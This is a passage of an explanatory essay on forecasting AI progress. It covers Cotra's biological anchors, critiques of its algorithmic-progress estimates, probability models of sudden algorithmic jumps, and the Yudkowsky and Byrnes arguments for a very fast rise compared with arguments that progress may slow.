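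According to Epoch AI's summary, she first estimated how much compute such a model would need with the algorithms of 2020. She treated the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible, and made six estimates, called biological anchors, of the computation that went into "training" it. The lowest starts from the computation a brain performs up to the age of 32 and has a median of about 10^28 FLOP. The highest counts the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons, about 10^41 FLOP. The anchor she gave the most weight, 30%, has a median of 3 × 10^34 FLOP. It assumes that the neural network computes about as fast as a brain, and that it takes between 17 minutes and 12 days of experience to tell whether a change to the network has helped. GPT-3, the most advanced model of 2020, took about 10^23 FLOP to train.

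Cotra then estimated how fast developers would close the gap:

- The price of computation halves about every 2.5 years.
- From 2025, spending on the largest training run doubles every two years, up to 1% of the GDP of the largest economy.
- Better algorithms halve the compute needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms, at three orders of magnitude by 2100 for the anchor with the most weight. In her forecasting model, the probability of a transformative AI model was about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100, and she chose 2050 as her median.

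Her main source on algorithms was Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time for image recognition. She lengthened it because researchers can work directly on a narrow test, but nobody could yet train a transformative model and measure progress on it. Her halving times describe incremental progress, and she mentioned "breakthrough" progress as a separate possibility. She warned that she had "done very little research into algorithmic progress trends" and had spent less time on them than on any other part of the model.

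### Why the date now looks too late

Nobody can score the forecast yet, because no transformative model has arrived. But in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, since most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

He mainly blames the algorithmic term. Cotra's halving times imply a gain of about 1.3-fold a year, while the later estimate he uses is threefold a year. He thinks AlexNet's level of accuracy was an easy target, that researchers had already found the simplest improvements for it, and that progress on harder tasks was faster.

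Alexander thinks Cotra came close on chip prices and on spending, though she left out the growing length of training runs. Yet modest errors compound. Her assumptions imply that training compute grows 1.9-fold a year from 2025, and the later estimate is 3.6-fold. Alexander's essay puts the whole distance to human-level AI at about 12 orders of magnitude, so a rough calculation can show what each correction does to the date:

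| Training compute | Algorithms | Effective compute per year | 12 orders after 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Cotra | 2.4-fold | 2051 |
| Cotra | Later estimate | 5.6-fold | 2036 |
| Later estimate | Cotra | 4.7-fold | 2038 |
| Later estimate | Later estimate | 10.7-fold | 2032 |

Correcting the estimate for algorithms alone brings the date forward by 15 years, compared with 13 for compute alone. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for 56% of the missing growth. Their true share is probably higher, because Cotra expected spending to grow faster before 2025 than the table assumes. In his text, Alexander writes that Cotra expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold, apparently by mistake, since that is his figure for the actual growth in training compute.

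The table leaves out Cotra's limits on algorithmic gains, which would also have to change. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, it would reach her limit for the rest of the century, three orders of magnitude, in a little over six years.

Alexander reports that John Crox reran a later model by Tom Davidson with newer numbers and got human-level AI in 2030. Faster growth rates accounted for only part of that change, moving the model's date for full automation of the economy from 2040 to late 2034. To reach 2030, Crox also had to raise the estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already do.

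The threefold rate is uncertain, since published estimates range from about 1.6-fold to 60-fold a year. If the true rate is near the bottom of that range, Cotra's algorithmic term was only slightly too low, and a date in the 2050s would look late mostly for other reasons. The blogger Nostalgebraist criticized the model at the time for depending on a few weakly supported numbers, and pointed out that its algorithmic forecast was based on one paper about image classifiers.

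Alexander attributes Cotra's error to using too shallow a trend, rather than to missing a jump. He finds only two sharp bends in the history of AI trends. The growth rate of training runs changed around 2010, before her forecast, and the growth rate of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete changed around 2024, when reasoning models arrived. But a smooth record doesn't rule out large inventions, because an advantage that grows with scale, like the Transformer's, can look like steady yearly progress.

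### A forecast with jumps

Suppose a target requires 10,000 times as much effective compute as developers have today, a gap of four orders of magnitude. If hardware and spending together add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, and algorithms add another 0.5, developers will reach the target in four years.

Now suppose that half of the algorithmic progress comes in jumps. Small improvements add a steady 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, and tenfold jumps, which occur on average once every four years, add another 0.25, so the average rate is the same as before. The jumps follow a Poisson process, meaning that a jump is equally likely at any moment, however long ago the last one happened.

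Everything except the jumps adds 0.75 orders of magnitude a year. Without a jump, the target of 4 orders takes 4 ÷ 0.75 years, or 5 years 4 months. Each jump supplies one of those orders, which saves up to 1 year 4 months. A jump saves the full amount whenever it comes, as long as it comes before the other three orders are complete.

The expected number of jumps in t years is t/4. The probability of no jump is e^(−t/4), and the probability of exactly one is (t/4) × e^(−t/4). The chances of reaching the target are therefore as follows:

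| Time | Jumps required | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year 4 months | 3 | 1 − e^(−1/3) × (1 + 1/3 + 1/18) | 0.5% |
| 2 years 8 months | 2 | 1 − e^(−2/3) × (1 + 2/3) | 14% |
| 4 years | 1 | 1 − e^(−1) | 63% |
| 5 years 4 months | 0 | | 100% |

The median is still four years, and the mean is only slightly later, at 4.1 years. The mean is later because the last jump sometimes overshoots the target, and the excess gain saves no time. The spread changes far more, from a single date in the steady forecast to an 80% range of 2 years 8 months to 5 years 4 months in the forecast with jumps.

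Larger, rarer jumps do move the median. A 100-fold jump every eight years gives the same average rate, but there is a 51% chance that none will happen within 5 years 4 months, so the median moves to that date. The chance of reaching the target within 2 years 8 months also doubles, to 28%. A forecaster who expects rare, very large jumps should choose a later median and assign more probability to very early dates.

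The latest date depends on the steady part of the model. If budgets shrink or small improvements run out, reaching the target could take much longer than 5 years 4 months.

### Counting a jump twice

A measured average already includes any jumps from the period it covers. In the model, algorithms improve by an average of 0.5 orders of magnitude a year over the long run. If a forecaster took 0.5 as the steady rate and then added tenfold jumps, the forecast would have a median of three years and a latest date of four years, when the correct median is four years.

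Hernandez and Brown's data show how easily this can happen. Their 16-month halving time includes GoogLeNet's 4.3-fold gain. Without it, the other networks' gains multiply to about 10-fold over seven years, a halving time of 25 months. A forecaster who wants to add jumps the size of GoogLeNet's should start from 25 months, because the 16-month figure already includes one such jump every seven years.

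An average rate may already include a particular jump, depending on the dates it covers and what the researchers measured. Ho and colleagues estimated their rate from data that end in 2023 and concern how well models predict text, so a forecaster can add the later gain from reasoning models to it. Anson Ho's guess of tenfold a year is meant to cover reasoning as well, so adding a separate gain for reasoning models would count it twice.

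### What a short record can show

A forecaster using the jump model needs to know how often jumps occur, but a few years of data allow only a rough estimate. Suppose a 12-year record contains three tenfold jumps. The average is one every four years, as in the model, but a standard 90% confidence interval runs from one every 1.5 years to one every 15 years. With the rest of the model unchanged, the chance of reaching the target within four years could be from 24% to 92%.

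A longer list of measurements doesn't solve this problem if it covers the same years. Ho and colleagues used more than 200 evaluations of language models, but these span only about a decade of inventions. One version of their paper gives a 90% range of 2 to 22 months for the halving time, wider than the 5 to 14 months in another version.

If the steady model uses the wider range, and hardware and spending still add 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, the forecast runs from 1 year 9 months to six years. That spread is wider than the one the jumps produced, so for a target this close, improving the estimate of the average rate may matter more than deciding how much of it comes in jumps.

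### Updating after a jump

Suppose the forecaster started with the steady model and one year has passed, so three orders of magnitude remain. A new method then improves algorithms tenfold, which leaves two. The new date depends on what happens next:

| Explanation of the jump | Algorithmic progress afterward | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| Early arrival of expected progress | None for two years, then 0.5 orders a year | 4 years |
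| Level shift | 0.5 orders a year | 3 years |
| Rate change | 1 order a year | 2 years 4 months |

In the top row, the jump uses up improvements that would otherwise have come gradually, and the old trend catches up after two years, so the original date doesn't move. Something like this may have happened in chess, where Grace found no clear progress for several years after Rybka 3.

For the year after the jump, the three explanations predict no further algorithmic gain, a gain of about threefold and a gain of about tenfold. These can be hard to tell apart because estimates of algorithmic progress are imprecise. Suppose the measurement has a standard error of 0.3 orders of magnitude, or a factor of two, and the forecaster considers a level shift and a rate change equally likely. An observed gain of eightfold, close to what a rate change predicts, would raise the probability of a rate change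 only from 50% to 70%. Under a rate change, developers would reach the target four months after that measurement, so conclusive evidence might come too late to be useful.

The right comparison is with the first system that used the new method, because a scale-dependent gain over the old method keeps growing with training compute. Developers can check for such a gain without waiting a year, by training the old and new designs at several sizes. If the advantage is the same at every size, a level shift is the better assumption unless researchers start finding further improvements unusually quickly. A forecaster also shouldn't assume a method's early pace will continue if its budget started small, as reinforcement learning's did for reasoning models.

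One jump should also change the estimate of how often jumps happen, but usually not by much. If the earlier record had three jumps in 12 years, it now has four in 13, or one every 3 years 3 months instead of one every four years. A quiet period should change the estimate too. If four more years had passed without a jump after the first 12, the average would have been one every 5 years 4 months.

Sometimes the same evidence justifies changing both the level and the rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* revises both for software engineering (SWE). It raises an earlier estimate of how long a task AI systems can manage when the results are easy to check, from about four times the length on METR's tests to around 20 times. It concludes that AI is further along than expected and that progress in 2026 will be faster than in 2025, not a bit slower as previously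 expected. The second conclusion needed a separate reason, which was that more useful AI systems speed up AI research.

### Algorithmic progress in other models

Cotra used algorithmic progress to reduce the compute a target requires. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model uses it to multiply the physical compute developers can afford, which depends on investment and hardware prices. Halving the requirement and doubling the supply have the same effect on the forecast date, but Cotra's version allows a different rate of algorithmic progress for each anchor. With a single multiplier, a new method brings every target closer by the same factor, even if the method helps mainly with short tasks.

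*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* also uses a single multiplier, but it predicts the length of tasks that AI systems can complete. Researchers can therefore check its predictions against new measurements every few months, whereas Cotra's forecast of a transformative model may take decades to test.

The AI Futures Project uses the length of coding tasks to set its target. Its original model forecast when a leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The model used METR's measurements to estimate how much effective compute that would take. The project's August 2026 update moved the forecast dates only slightly earlier.

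One of GPT-5's developers has said that it treats the model as having 10,000 times the effective compute of GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimates suggest that training compute grew only 2.5- to fivefold between the two models, which leaves a factor of 2,000 to 4,000 for everything else. Over the 29 months between them, that is 23- to 31-fold a year. Reasoning models arrived during those months, so a forecaster who projects that rate forward assumes that gains as large as theirs will keep coming at the same pace.

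## The argument that sudden gains make rapid advance likely

Cotra's model and many later ones assume that better algorithms steadily reduce the computation needed for training. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, instead expects researchers to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with a method that forecasters don't know about, rather than a more efficient version of today's methods. AGI means AI that can do every kind of intellectual work about as well as people.

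*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (Yudkowsky 2021) argues that when AGI arrives depends on how much computing power exists, how much researchers know about AI, and how much computing power they need at each level of knowledge. Only the first is easy to graph. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a brain does about 10 trillion operations a second and predicted human-level AI around 2010, when he expected supercomputers to be that fast. Supercomputers reached that speed in 2008, but nobody knew how to write human-level AI.

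Moravec's date was too early because he assumed that the knowledge needed to build AI would be available as soon as the hardware was. Yudkowsky expects Cotra's date to be too late. She estimated the cost of training brain-sized networks with known techniques, so her figure, like Rivest's for factoring, is best read as an upper limit. Her limit is less certain than Rivest's, though, because his method would certainly have worked, and nobody has shown that hers would produce a transformative model at the cost she estimated.

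Yudkowsky also applied Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress to the past. He calculated that it implies a network using only pre-Transformer techniques could match GPT-2 with about twice the compute, and a program limited to the techniques of 2006 could play professional-level Go with 8 to 16 times AlphaGo's compute. He finds both implausible. Later experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support him on the first, since their curves imply that the Transformer had about a 77-fold advantage for typical training runs of 2017. Part of the error comes from Cotra's slow rate, though. At Ho and colleagues' rate, two years of progress would reduce the compute needed by a factor of eight instead of two. Yudkowsky also picked two of the largest steps in the field's history, and a steady rate that is right over 20 years can still be badly wrong across either step.

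An unexpected method could make AI advances arrive earlier without making them rapid. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) illustrates the case for rapid advance with the first nuclear reactor, in which each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones. The reaction doubled every two minutes because it depended on a small share of neutrons that were released late. If the prompt neutrons, which are released immediately, had reached the same ratio alone, it would have doubled every tenth of a second. New chips are like the late neutrons because a large data center takes about two years to build, while new code is like the prompt ones because a programmer can run it the same day. An improvement of 0.1% an hour, constantly reinvested, compounds to about 6,300-fold in a year.

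Most of the speed in Yudkowsky's account comes from AI that improves itself. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects a very fast rise even without self-improvement. He thinks language models will never reach AGI, and that the human brain uses a much better learning method that nobody has discovered yet. Once researchers get that method to do anything impressive, he expects them to need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work, over 0 to 2 years, to reach superintelligence (AI that far exceeds people in essentially every field). A team of 15 to 20 people, the size of AlphaGo's, could do 30 person-years of work in two years or less.

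People in this debate call such a rise "foom", but they disagree about how fast it would be. *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, a critique, describes Yudkowsky's version as taking days or hours. In 2013 Yudkowsky himself allowed for anything from seconds to years.

The argument has four premises:

1. Large, unforeseen gains in algorithmic efficiency do happen.
2. Present AI is far from the limit, since people learn from much less data and energy.
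3. Developers could use a better method at once on hardware they already have.
4. Finding the method takes little large-scale experiment.

The conclusion is that forecasts based on trends understate the chance of a very fast rise. A forecast that assumes a constant rate gives a jump no chance at all, so the conclusion holds even if the probability of a jump is small. Byrnes goes much further and mainly expects a very fast rise.

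### Whether somebody would have found it already

The first premise is true as stated, but the argument depends on a large gain on a problem that well-funded companies are already trying to solve. Few such gains are on record, and a new way to multiply huge numbers is not one of them.

Paul Christiano objects that new methods usually start out weak and improve as people invest in them, so by the time one is powerful, it has already appeared in the trend data for years. As Byrnes presents the objection, a far better kind of AI would be so profitable that somebody would have found it by now.

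Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies with so much money at stake. *Foom & Doom 1* offers a few exceptions, including wheels on suitcases, a new shape of baseball bat, the original Bitcoin and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions. The suitcase and the bat are weak examples because neither had thousands of researchers working on it. Nuclear weapons are a better example because they were among the ten largest discontinuities that AI Impacts found.

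He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which able mathematicians have long failed to prove despite a $1 million prize, even though the proof may turn out to be short. But Christiano's objection depends on companies being able to sell a method that makes AI slightly better, whereas half a proof earns none of the prize.

Byrnes replies, more convincingly, that few people may be watching during the weak stage. Language models learn by imitating human text, so they acquire much human knowledge early. He expects a brain-like system to start from nothing and work its way up, as AlphaZero did in Go. It will attract little money or attention until it overtakes language models at something. After that, he thinks, it will need only a little more work to pass human level, because any obstacle to doing so would already have stopped it from becoming useful.

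Hardly anyone would then see the early progress, just as a record of Atlantic crossings didn't show the first 16 years of powered flight. But anyone who measured the new method by itself would see gradual progress. Researchers could therefore test this part of the argument by trying promising alternatives to language models on the same tasks every year. A method that went from useless to excellent between two tests would support Byrnes's view, while steady improvement over many years would support Christiano's.

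Byrnes also argues that progress would stay gradual only if something remained hard to fix for years after the new method's first impressive results, and he can't think of anything that would. He expects researchers to find many of the missing details in some 100,000 existing papers about the brain, which would become useful once somebody understood the brain's basic method. CPLEX's programmers did something similar on a small scale with their backlog of published mathematics. But there may still be an obstacle that nobody can name in advance.

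### How far present AI is from the limit

A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day for 20 years takes in about 220 million words. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, more than 60,000 times as many.

The gap in energy is smaller. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it uses about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over 20 years. V3's training took 2.788 million chip-hours, which at roughly 700 watts a chip is about 2 million kilowatt-hours, or more than 500 times what the brain uses.

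The gap in computation may be even smaller. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* estimates that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP in a lifetime, about a tenth of what V3 took. The commenter also estimates that this much computation cost around $200,000 at the time. Nobody knows the true figure, and Moravec's estimate of the brain's speed would give about 6 × 10^21 operations in 20 years, almost 50 times fewer.

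These comparisons are not quite fair, because V3 can answer questions on more subjects than any one person has studied, and a child also learns from seeing and handling things. Still, a factor of 60,000 leaves plenty of room for a more efficient learner.

Yudkowsky thinks even the brain is far from the limit. A typical neuron fires at most about 200 times a second, so the brain can take only about 100 steps in a row in the time it needs to recognize something. A processor takes billions of steps a second, and a machine that does 1,000 operations one after another can imitate one that does 1,000 at once, but the reverse is not generally true. He adds that the brain uses about half a million times the minimum energy that physics requires for its computation. But that energy figure concerns the brain's materials and is weak evidence of how good its way of learning is.

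The main difficulty for the second premise is that evolution has already shaped a newborn's brain over hundreds of millions of years. Cotra's highest anchor, about 10^41 FLOP, is an estimate of the computation that process took. If AI developers had to repeat much of that computation, a child's 220 million words would be only the last stage of an enormous training run.

Byrnes answers that whatever evolution passed on must fit in the genome. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which a computer can store in 750 megabytes. V3's 671 billion parameters take up about 900 times as much space at one byte each, so a child can't inherit anything like the contents of a trained language model. But even a short set of instructions may take a very long search to find. Byrnes also points out how little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, but that would show that intelligence is simple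 only if the chimpanzee brain were simple too.

Yudkowsky gives no weight to how much computation evolution used, because engineers, unlike evolution, understand something of what they are building. He is surely right that engineers can search with less computation, but his argument doesn't include an estimate of how much less, which a forecaster needs.

Some evidence for a better learning method could equally be evidence for inherited structure. Byrnes notes that deaf children in Nicaragua created a grammatical language without having one around them, and that a language model trained without any grammatical text would not do this. The children may have had a better general way of learning, or they may have been born with brains prepared for grammar.

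Another commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* doubts that a much better method exists, because several newer designs, such as Mamba and xLSTM, match the Transformer without clearly beating it. A reply suggests that all these designs may share a limit because they share a general approach. For instance, they all learn mainly by predicting text.

Training a network from scratch to fluency on a few hundred million words would directly confirm the second premise. The premise is much harder to refute, because failing to find a better method doesn't show that none exists. But there would be good reason to doubt it if designs that don't learn by predicting text also stopped improving at the Transformer's level of efficiency.

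### Hardware that is already installed

The first users of the fast Fourier transform, the creators of AlexNet and the developers of chatbots all benefited from a hardware overhang. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) reports that before ChatGPT appeared in 2022, factories were making close to 100 million graphics processors a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to new designs. It also reports that the world's supply of AI computing has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022.

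By 2026 those chips were busy. Second Thoughts reports frequent outages at Anthropic and says the company accidentally made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse at least three times while trying to free up computing capacity. If every chip is already in use, it might seem that none would be free to run a new method.

But an overhang can exist even when every chip is in use, if the owner prefers a new use to the old one. A more efficient method can also free the chips that the new use needs. Suppose a company uses 80% of its chips to serve customers and 20% for research and training. If a new method does the customers' work with a tenth of the computation, it frees 72% of the chips, and research and training can grow to 92%, or 4.6 times their earlier share. Customers might ask for more and use some of the freed chips, but the company could decide how much to give them.

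The size of the overhang depends on the method. A 1,000-fold increase since early 2022 averages about fivefold a year, roughly the rate at which the largest training runs have grown. For a method that always benefits from more computation, the overhang is therefore no larger relative to current training runs than it was in 2022, but it is far larger for a method that needs a fixed amount. Grok 4's training took about 1,700 times the commenter's estimate for a human lifetime, so a developer who could make AI learn as efficiently as a brain could train about 1,700 such systems with the same computation.

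AI Impacts argues that easy copying would magnify an existing jump but not cause one. In its example, a new audio player can spread quickly to many machines, but on each it replaces a player that was only slightly worse. Likewise, millions of copies of a new AI system would make a sudden difference only if the system were much better than what had been running on the same chips.

The third premise also depends on the new method running well on existing chips. Graphics processors happened to suit AlexNet, but a brain-like method might need different hardware.

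Reasoning models provide some support for the premise. Several companies adopted the method within months of o1's release, without waiting for a new generation of chips. An important new method that could not be used for years because it needed special hardware would count against the premise.

### Whether small experiments are enough

Byrnes expects the decisive work to come from researchers who test toy models and publish openly. He guesses that a system with human-level ability could be trained from scratch on about one gaming graphics processor, and that tens of thousands of people or groups could then do it. He estimates that training would take a thousandth of the compute used to train language models in 2022.

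An idea usually takes longer to reach large models, because developers try it in small ones first and it has to keep working at each larger size before they risk an expensive training run on it. According to a participant in an online discussion of AI progress, OpenAI had a prototype of its reasoning method in November 2023, ten months before outsiders saw o1-preview. Small experiments can also miss gains that, like the Transformer's, grow with scale.

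A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* argues that large companies would still be first even with a new kind of AI. The commenter expects somebody with a much bigger cluster to train a system that can automate large parts of AI research, and to do so more than a year before a gaming processor is enough.

If a company's cluster is 10,000 times as powerful as a gaming processor, and better algorithms cut the compute required tenfold every year, the company reaches the goal four years before a hobbyist with one such processor. For the hobbyist to be only a month behind, the requirement would have to fall 10,000-fold in that month. Byrnes's basement scenario is therefore plausible only if the last improvements are enormous, or if the companies with clusters ignore the method until it needs little compute.

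Byrnes thinks the second could happen. He expects researchers to make the method efficient and split the work among many processors while it still seems irrelevant, because nobody wants to wait a year for each experiment. In a note he added in July 2026, he also argues that language models needed a long series of improvements partly because they depend so heavily on data and compute, and that brain-like AI would not. That would weaken the evidence from past training runs only if the next method works as he imagines.

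This is the least supported premise. To confirm it, someone would have to show that a method developed entirely in small models gives the same large advantage in a big one, with hardly any further research. If the most valuable new methods keep appearing only in large and expensive runs, Byrnes's scenario becomes less likely.

### AI Impacts' eleven arguments

AI Impacts collected eleven reasons to expect a discontinuity near the arrival of AGI, several of which overlap with the four premises. It finds none of them convincing but treats the matter as an open question.

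| Argument | Why it might bring a jump | AI Impacts' reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hominid variation | Humans achieve far more than their near relatives after little further evolution | Evolution was not selecting for science or engineering, and language may matter more than individual intelligence |
| Brain scaling | Somewhat larger brains seem to bring much greater ability, so more hardware might too | If so, developers would already be using a great deal of hardware |
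| Intelligence explosion | AI could speed up its own improvement | Feedback loops are common but very rarely come to dominate |
| One algorithm | Intelligence may depend on one simple idea | People have invented many simple things, and discontinuities are still rare |
| Deployment scaling | Copying a finished system is cheap | The copies replace software that is only slightly worse |
| Train vs. test | A developer with enough computing power to find a design can run a huge number of copies | The copies again replace slightly worse software |
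| Starting high | The first AGI may do very well at something no machine could do before | If the ability matters, people were probably already achieving similar results in other ways |
| AlphaZero | It may have been a jump in playing several games with one system | Perhaps nobody had put much effort into that before |
| Uneven skills | A system that matches people at everything will far exceed them at some things | People can often use those strengths before the system replaces anyone |
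| Payoff thresholds | Steady technical progress can suddenly become valuable | Developers will spend more to reach a valuable threshold, which offsets much of the gain |
| Human competition | Slightly surpassing people may be worth far more than falling slightly short | People differ in skill, and machines will overtake them at different times on different tasks |

AI Impacts illustrates the reply about payoff thresholds with a hypothetical gun that becomes 100 times more useful once its bullets exceed 500 meters a second. Manufacturers would be willing to spend almost 100 times as much to make one. Bullet speed might then jump, but buyers would get little more for their money. Nuclear weapons may have been a real example, since they brought a jump in explosive power per kilogram but not obviously in destruction per dollar.

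The reply works only if developers know about the threshold and can reach it by spending more. A company can't deliberately pay for an insight that nobody knows is missing, so the reply does little to counter Byrnes's argument.

The "One algorithm" argument is closest to Byrnes's view. AI Impacts would find it compelling if somebody gave strong reasons to think intelligence is unusually simple and showed that very simple inventions tend to cause discontinuities. Byrnes's points about the genome and the brain address the first condition, but he has only a few examples for the second. *Intelligence Isn’t Ineffable*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that people can in principle understand intelligence, because it has structure and because claims that something is beyond understanding have a very poor record in science. Even if that is right, the explanation could be very long, so the argument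 doesn't show that intelligence is simple.

When AI Impacts wrote its list, it had verified only about five discontinuities of more than ten years of progress. It has since counted more, which gives it less reason to call the base rate "extremely low", even allowing for how it chose its cases.

### How likely a breakthrough is

Few people in this debate give probabilities. The participant who described OpenAI's prototype gave about a 10% chance that a breakthrough takes AI from well below "very powerful" to that level in about a month. They gave about 40%, with a lot of uncertainty, to a slower version, in which very powerful AI arrives while a method invented within the past year is making progress much faster than usual. A participant in a related discussion gave about a 65% chance that AGI, if it arrives before 2035, will come largely from scaling up language models, which leaves about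 35% for other routes, including Byrnes's.

Byrnes puts AGI "probably 5–25 years" from 2025, but adds that nobody really knows. Yudkowsky offers few numbers, though Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* mentions that he gave the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, not entirely seriously. A date does not settle how fast AI will advance, since it could reach human level by 2030 along a smooth trend.

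A forecaster can see how much each premise matters by giving each one a probability, assuming the others hold. Suppose the forecaster is 95% sure that much more efficient AI is possible and 90% sure that it would run on existing chips. The forecaster also gives a 40% chance that somebody finds a large enough gain in the next 20 years, and a 25% chance that finding it takes little large-scale experimentation. Multiplying these gives about a 9% chance of a very fast rise of the kind Byrnes describes.

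If the forecaster became certain about both efficiency and hardware, the result would rise only to 10%. Certainty alone that somebody will find the gain would raise it to 21%, and certainty alone that small experiments are enough would raise it to 34%. These percentages are invented, but anyone who finds the second and third premises much easier to believe than the others will get a similar pattern. The brain's efficiency and the huge stock of chips show that a very fast rise is possible, but its probability depends mostly on whether somebody soon finds a much better method and can develop it without years of large training runs.

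## The argument that sudden gains make continued rapid advance uncertain

Dependence on rare discoveries is also a reason to doubt that rapid progress will continue. If much of AI's past progress came from a few inventions, and nobody knows when the next one will come, then a forecaster who projects the past rate forward is assuming that researchers will keep making such inventions as often as before.

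### The argument from luck

The best evidence for this comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who attribute 88% of the efficiency gain they reconstruct for 2012–2023 to the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction. The other improvements they counted raised efficiency only 2.6-fold in total, or 9% a year over 11 years, while overall efficiency grew 2.1-fold a year. The 9% figure understates the rest of software progress because it leaves out better data. Still, progress over the period might have looked much slower without the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction.

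Forecasters often choose fields that have recently advanced quickly, which makes the problem worse. Suppose 100 fields of technology each average one invention per decade that brings a tenfold gain, and these inventions arrive at random times. In any decade, about eight fields will get three or more, and those eight will attract investors and forecasters. Yet the expected number for each of them in the next decade is still one. Anyone who studies a field because of its recent success should expect somewhat slower progress than its record suggests, unless something other than chance explains the record.

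An earlier result from Ho and colleagues counts against the importance of these two ideas. They let the benefit of larger models and more data vary over the years, and found so little change that they left it out of their main equation. But they compared published models that differed in many ways. Gundlach and colleagues trained Transformers and LSTMs themselves under similar conditions, so their result deserves more weight here, even though their models were small.

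Gundlach and colleagues also warn that AI progress may be "more brittle than commonly assumed", because it needs both new breakthroughs and ever more computation. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* illustrates this with an extreme model in which an algorithm's efficiency helps only up to the level of training compute. With training compute fixed at 100 units, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 makes the system ten times more capable, but raising it from 100 to 1,000 doesn't improve it further.

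The same paper suggests that developers may have found methods that work well in huge training runs because they were building huge training runs, rather than by luck, and would otherwise have had no reason to look. If so, new methods should keep coming as long as the runs keep growing. The Chinchilla correction fits this explanation well, since the mistake mattered little until models became large. The Transformer fits less well because, although its inventors designed it to make better use of parallel processors, they trained the largest version in their 2017 paper on eight graphics processors in three and a half days.

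### When ideas become harder to find

Even with average luck, each new gain may take more research than the last. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, treat growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their productivity. The number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35% a year for nearly half a century. But sustaining that pace eventually took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so their productivity fell by about 6.8% a year.

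They found similar declines in research productivity elsewhere, including about 5% a year for crop yields. Across the US economy, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s and research productivity has fallen 41-fold, so growth has slowed by a factor of less than two.

A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects to the word "harder" in the title of Bloom and colleagues' paper. After 25 doublings, chips were over 32 million times as dense as at the start. One more doubling would add as much density as all the earlier ones together, so it is hardly surprising that it takes more people. Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. But AI forecasters project exponential growth, so they need to know how much effort the next doubling will take.

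AI research has expanded much faster than research on chips. As a rough calibration, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs (mainly staff and computation for experiments) both triple every year. At those rates, efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles.

Suppose research effort then stayed at its current level. Because effort had been tripling every year, all past research would equal only about 11 months of work at the current pace. Another five years would add 60 months, raising both total research and efficiency about 6.5-fold. If effort had kept tripling, efficiency would have risen 243-fold over the same five years.

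In this calculation, progress slows even without bad luck because research effort stops growing. No company can triple its staff every year for long. A company that started with 5,000 employees and did so would have nearly 300 million after ten years. AI systems that do research might supply the extra effort instead.

### Proven limits

For some problems, mathematicians have proved that no further large gain is possible. Such a proof, called a lower bound, shows that every method of a certain kind needs at least a certain number of steps. The textbook example is sorting by comparison, in which a program determines the order of a list only by comparing two items at a time.

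Three names can be in six orders. Each comparison has two possible results, so two comparisons have at most four combinations, too few to tell six orders apart. Every method therefore needs at least three comparisons in the worst case.

A sequence of k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders, and n names have n × (n − 1) × … × 1 possible orders. Sorting them therefore requires roughly n log₂ n − 1.44n comparisons or more in the worst case. For a million names, this minimum is about 18.49 million. Merge sort never needs more than about 18.95 million, so no other comparison sort can reduce that worst case by more than about 2.4%.

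The proof doesn't cover methods that sort without comparing items. To sort a million exam marks between 0 and 100, counting sort counts how often each mark occurs and then writes the marks out in order. Sherry and Thompson treat such methods as a separate algorithm family and give counting sort's running time as 4n steps, or about 4 million here.

No known lower bound on the computation needed to train AI is close to what present methods use, and people's ability to learn from far less text suggests there is room for improvement. But some parts of training can improve only so much. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* gives the example of low-level chip code that is already 50% efficient and so can improve by at most a factor of two. Parts that don't improve also limit the overall gain. If two necessary processes each take half of the computation, making one of them 1,000 times more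 efficient slightly less than doubles overall efficiency.

The lack of a proven limit doesn't guarantee progress either. Nobody has proved outright that edit distance needs about n² steps, yet researchers have barely improved on the standard method in half a century.

### Why progress might stay steady anyway

If many researchers pursue separate ideas, their good and bad luck tends to average out. Suppose tenfold inventions arrive at random in a field, and four are expected over some period. The expected gain is four orders of magnitude, with a standard deviation of two, so a total of two or six orders would not be unusual. If the same expected progress comes from 1.2-fold gains, the size that Dario Amodei says companies often find, the field needs about 50 of them, and the total will be between 3.4 and 4.6 orders about two times in three.

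Averaging across many teams smooths out only the small gains. Having a hundred teams improve the Transformer does not make the timing of its replacement predictable. The teams are also not fully independent, since they use similar chips and data, and some of their improvements overlap.

Recent progress is a better reason for confidence. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that AI systems had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, probably because of better data. Patel and Han attribute much of the progress of the past two years to reinforcement learning. Developers therefore kept advancing without a large increase in training compute or another change as large as the Transformer.

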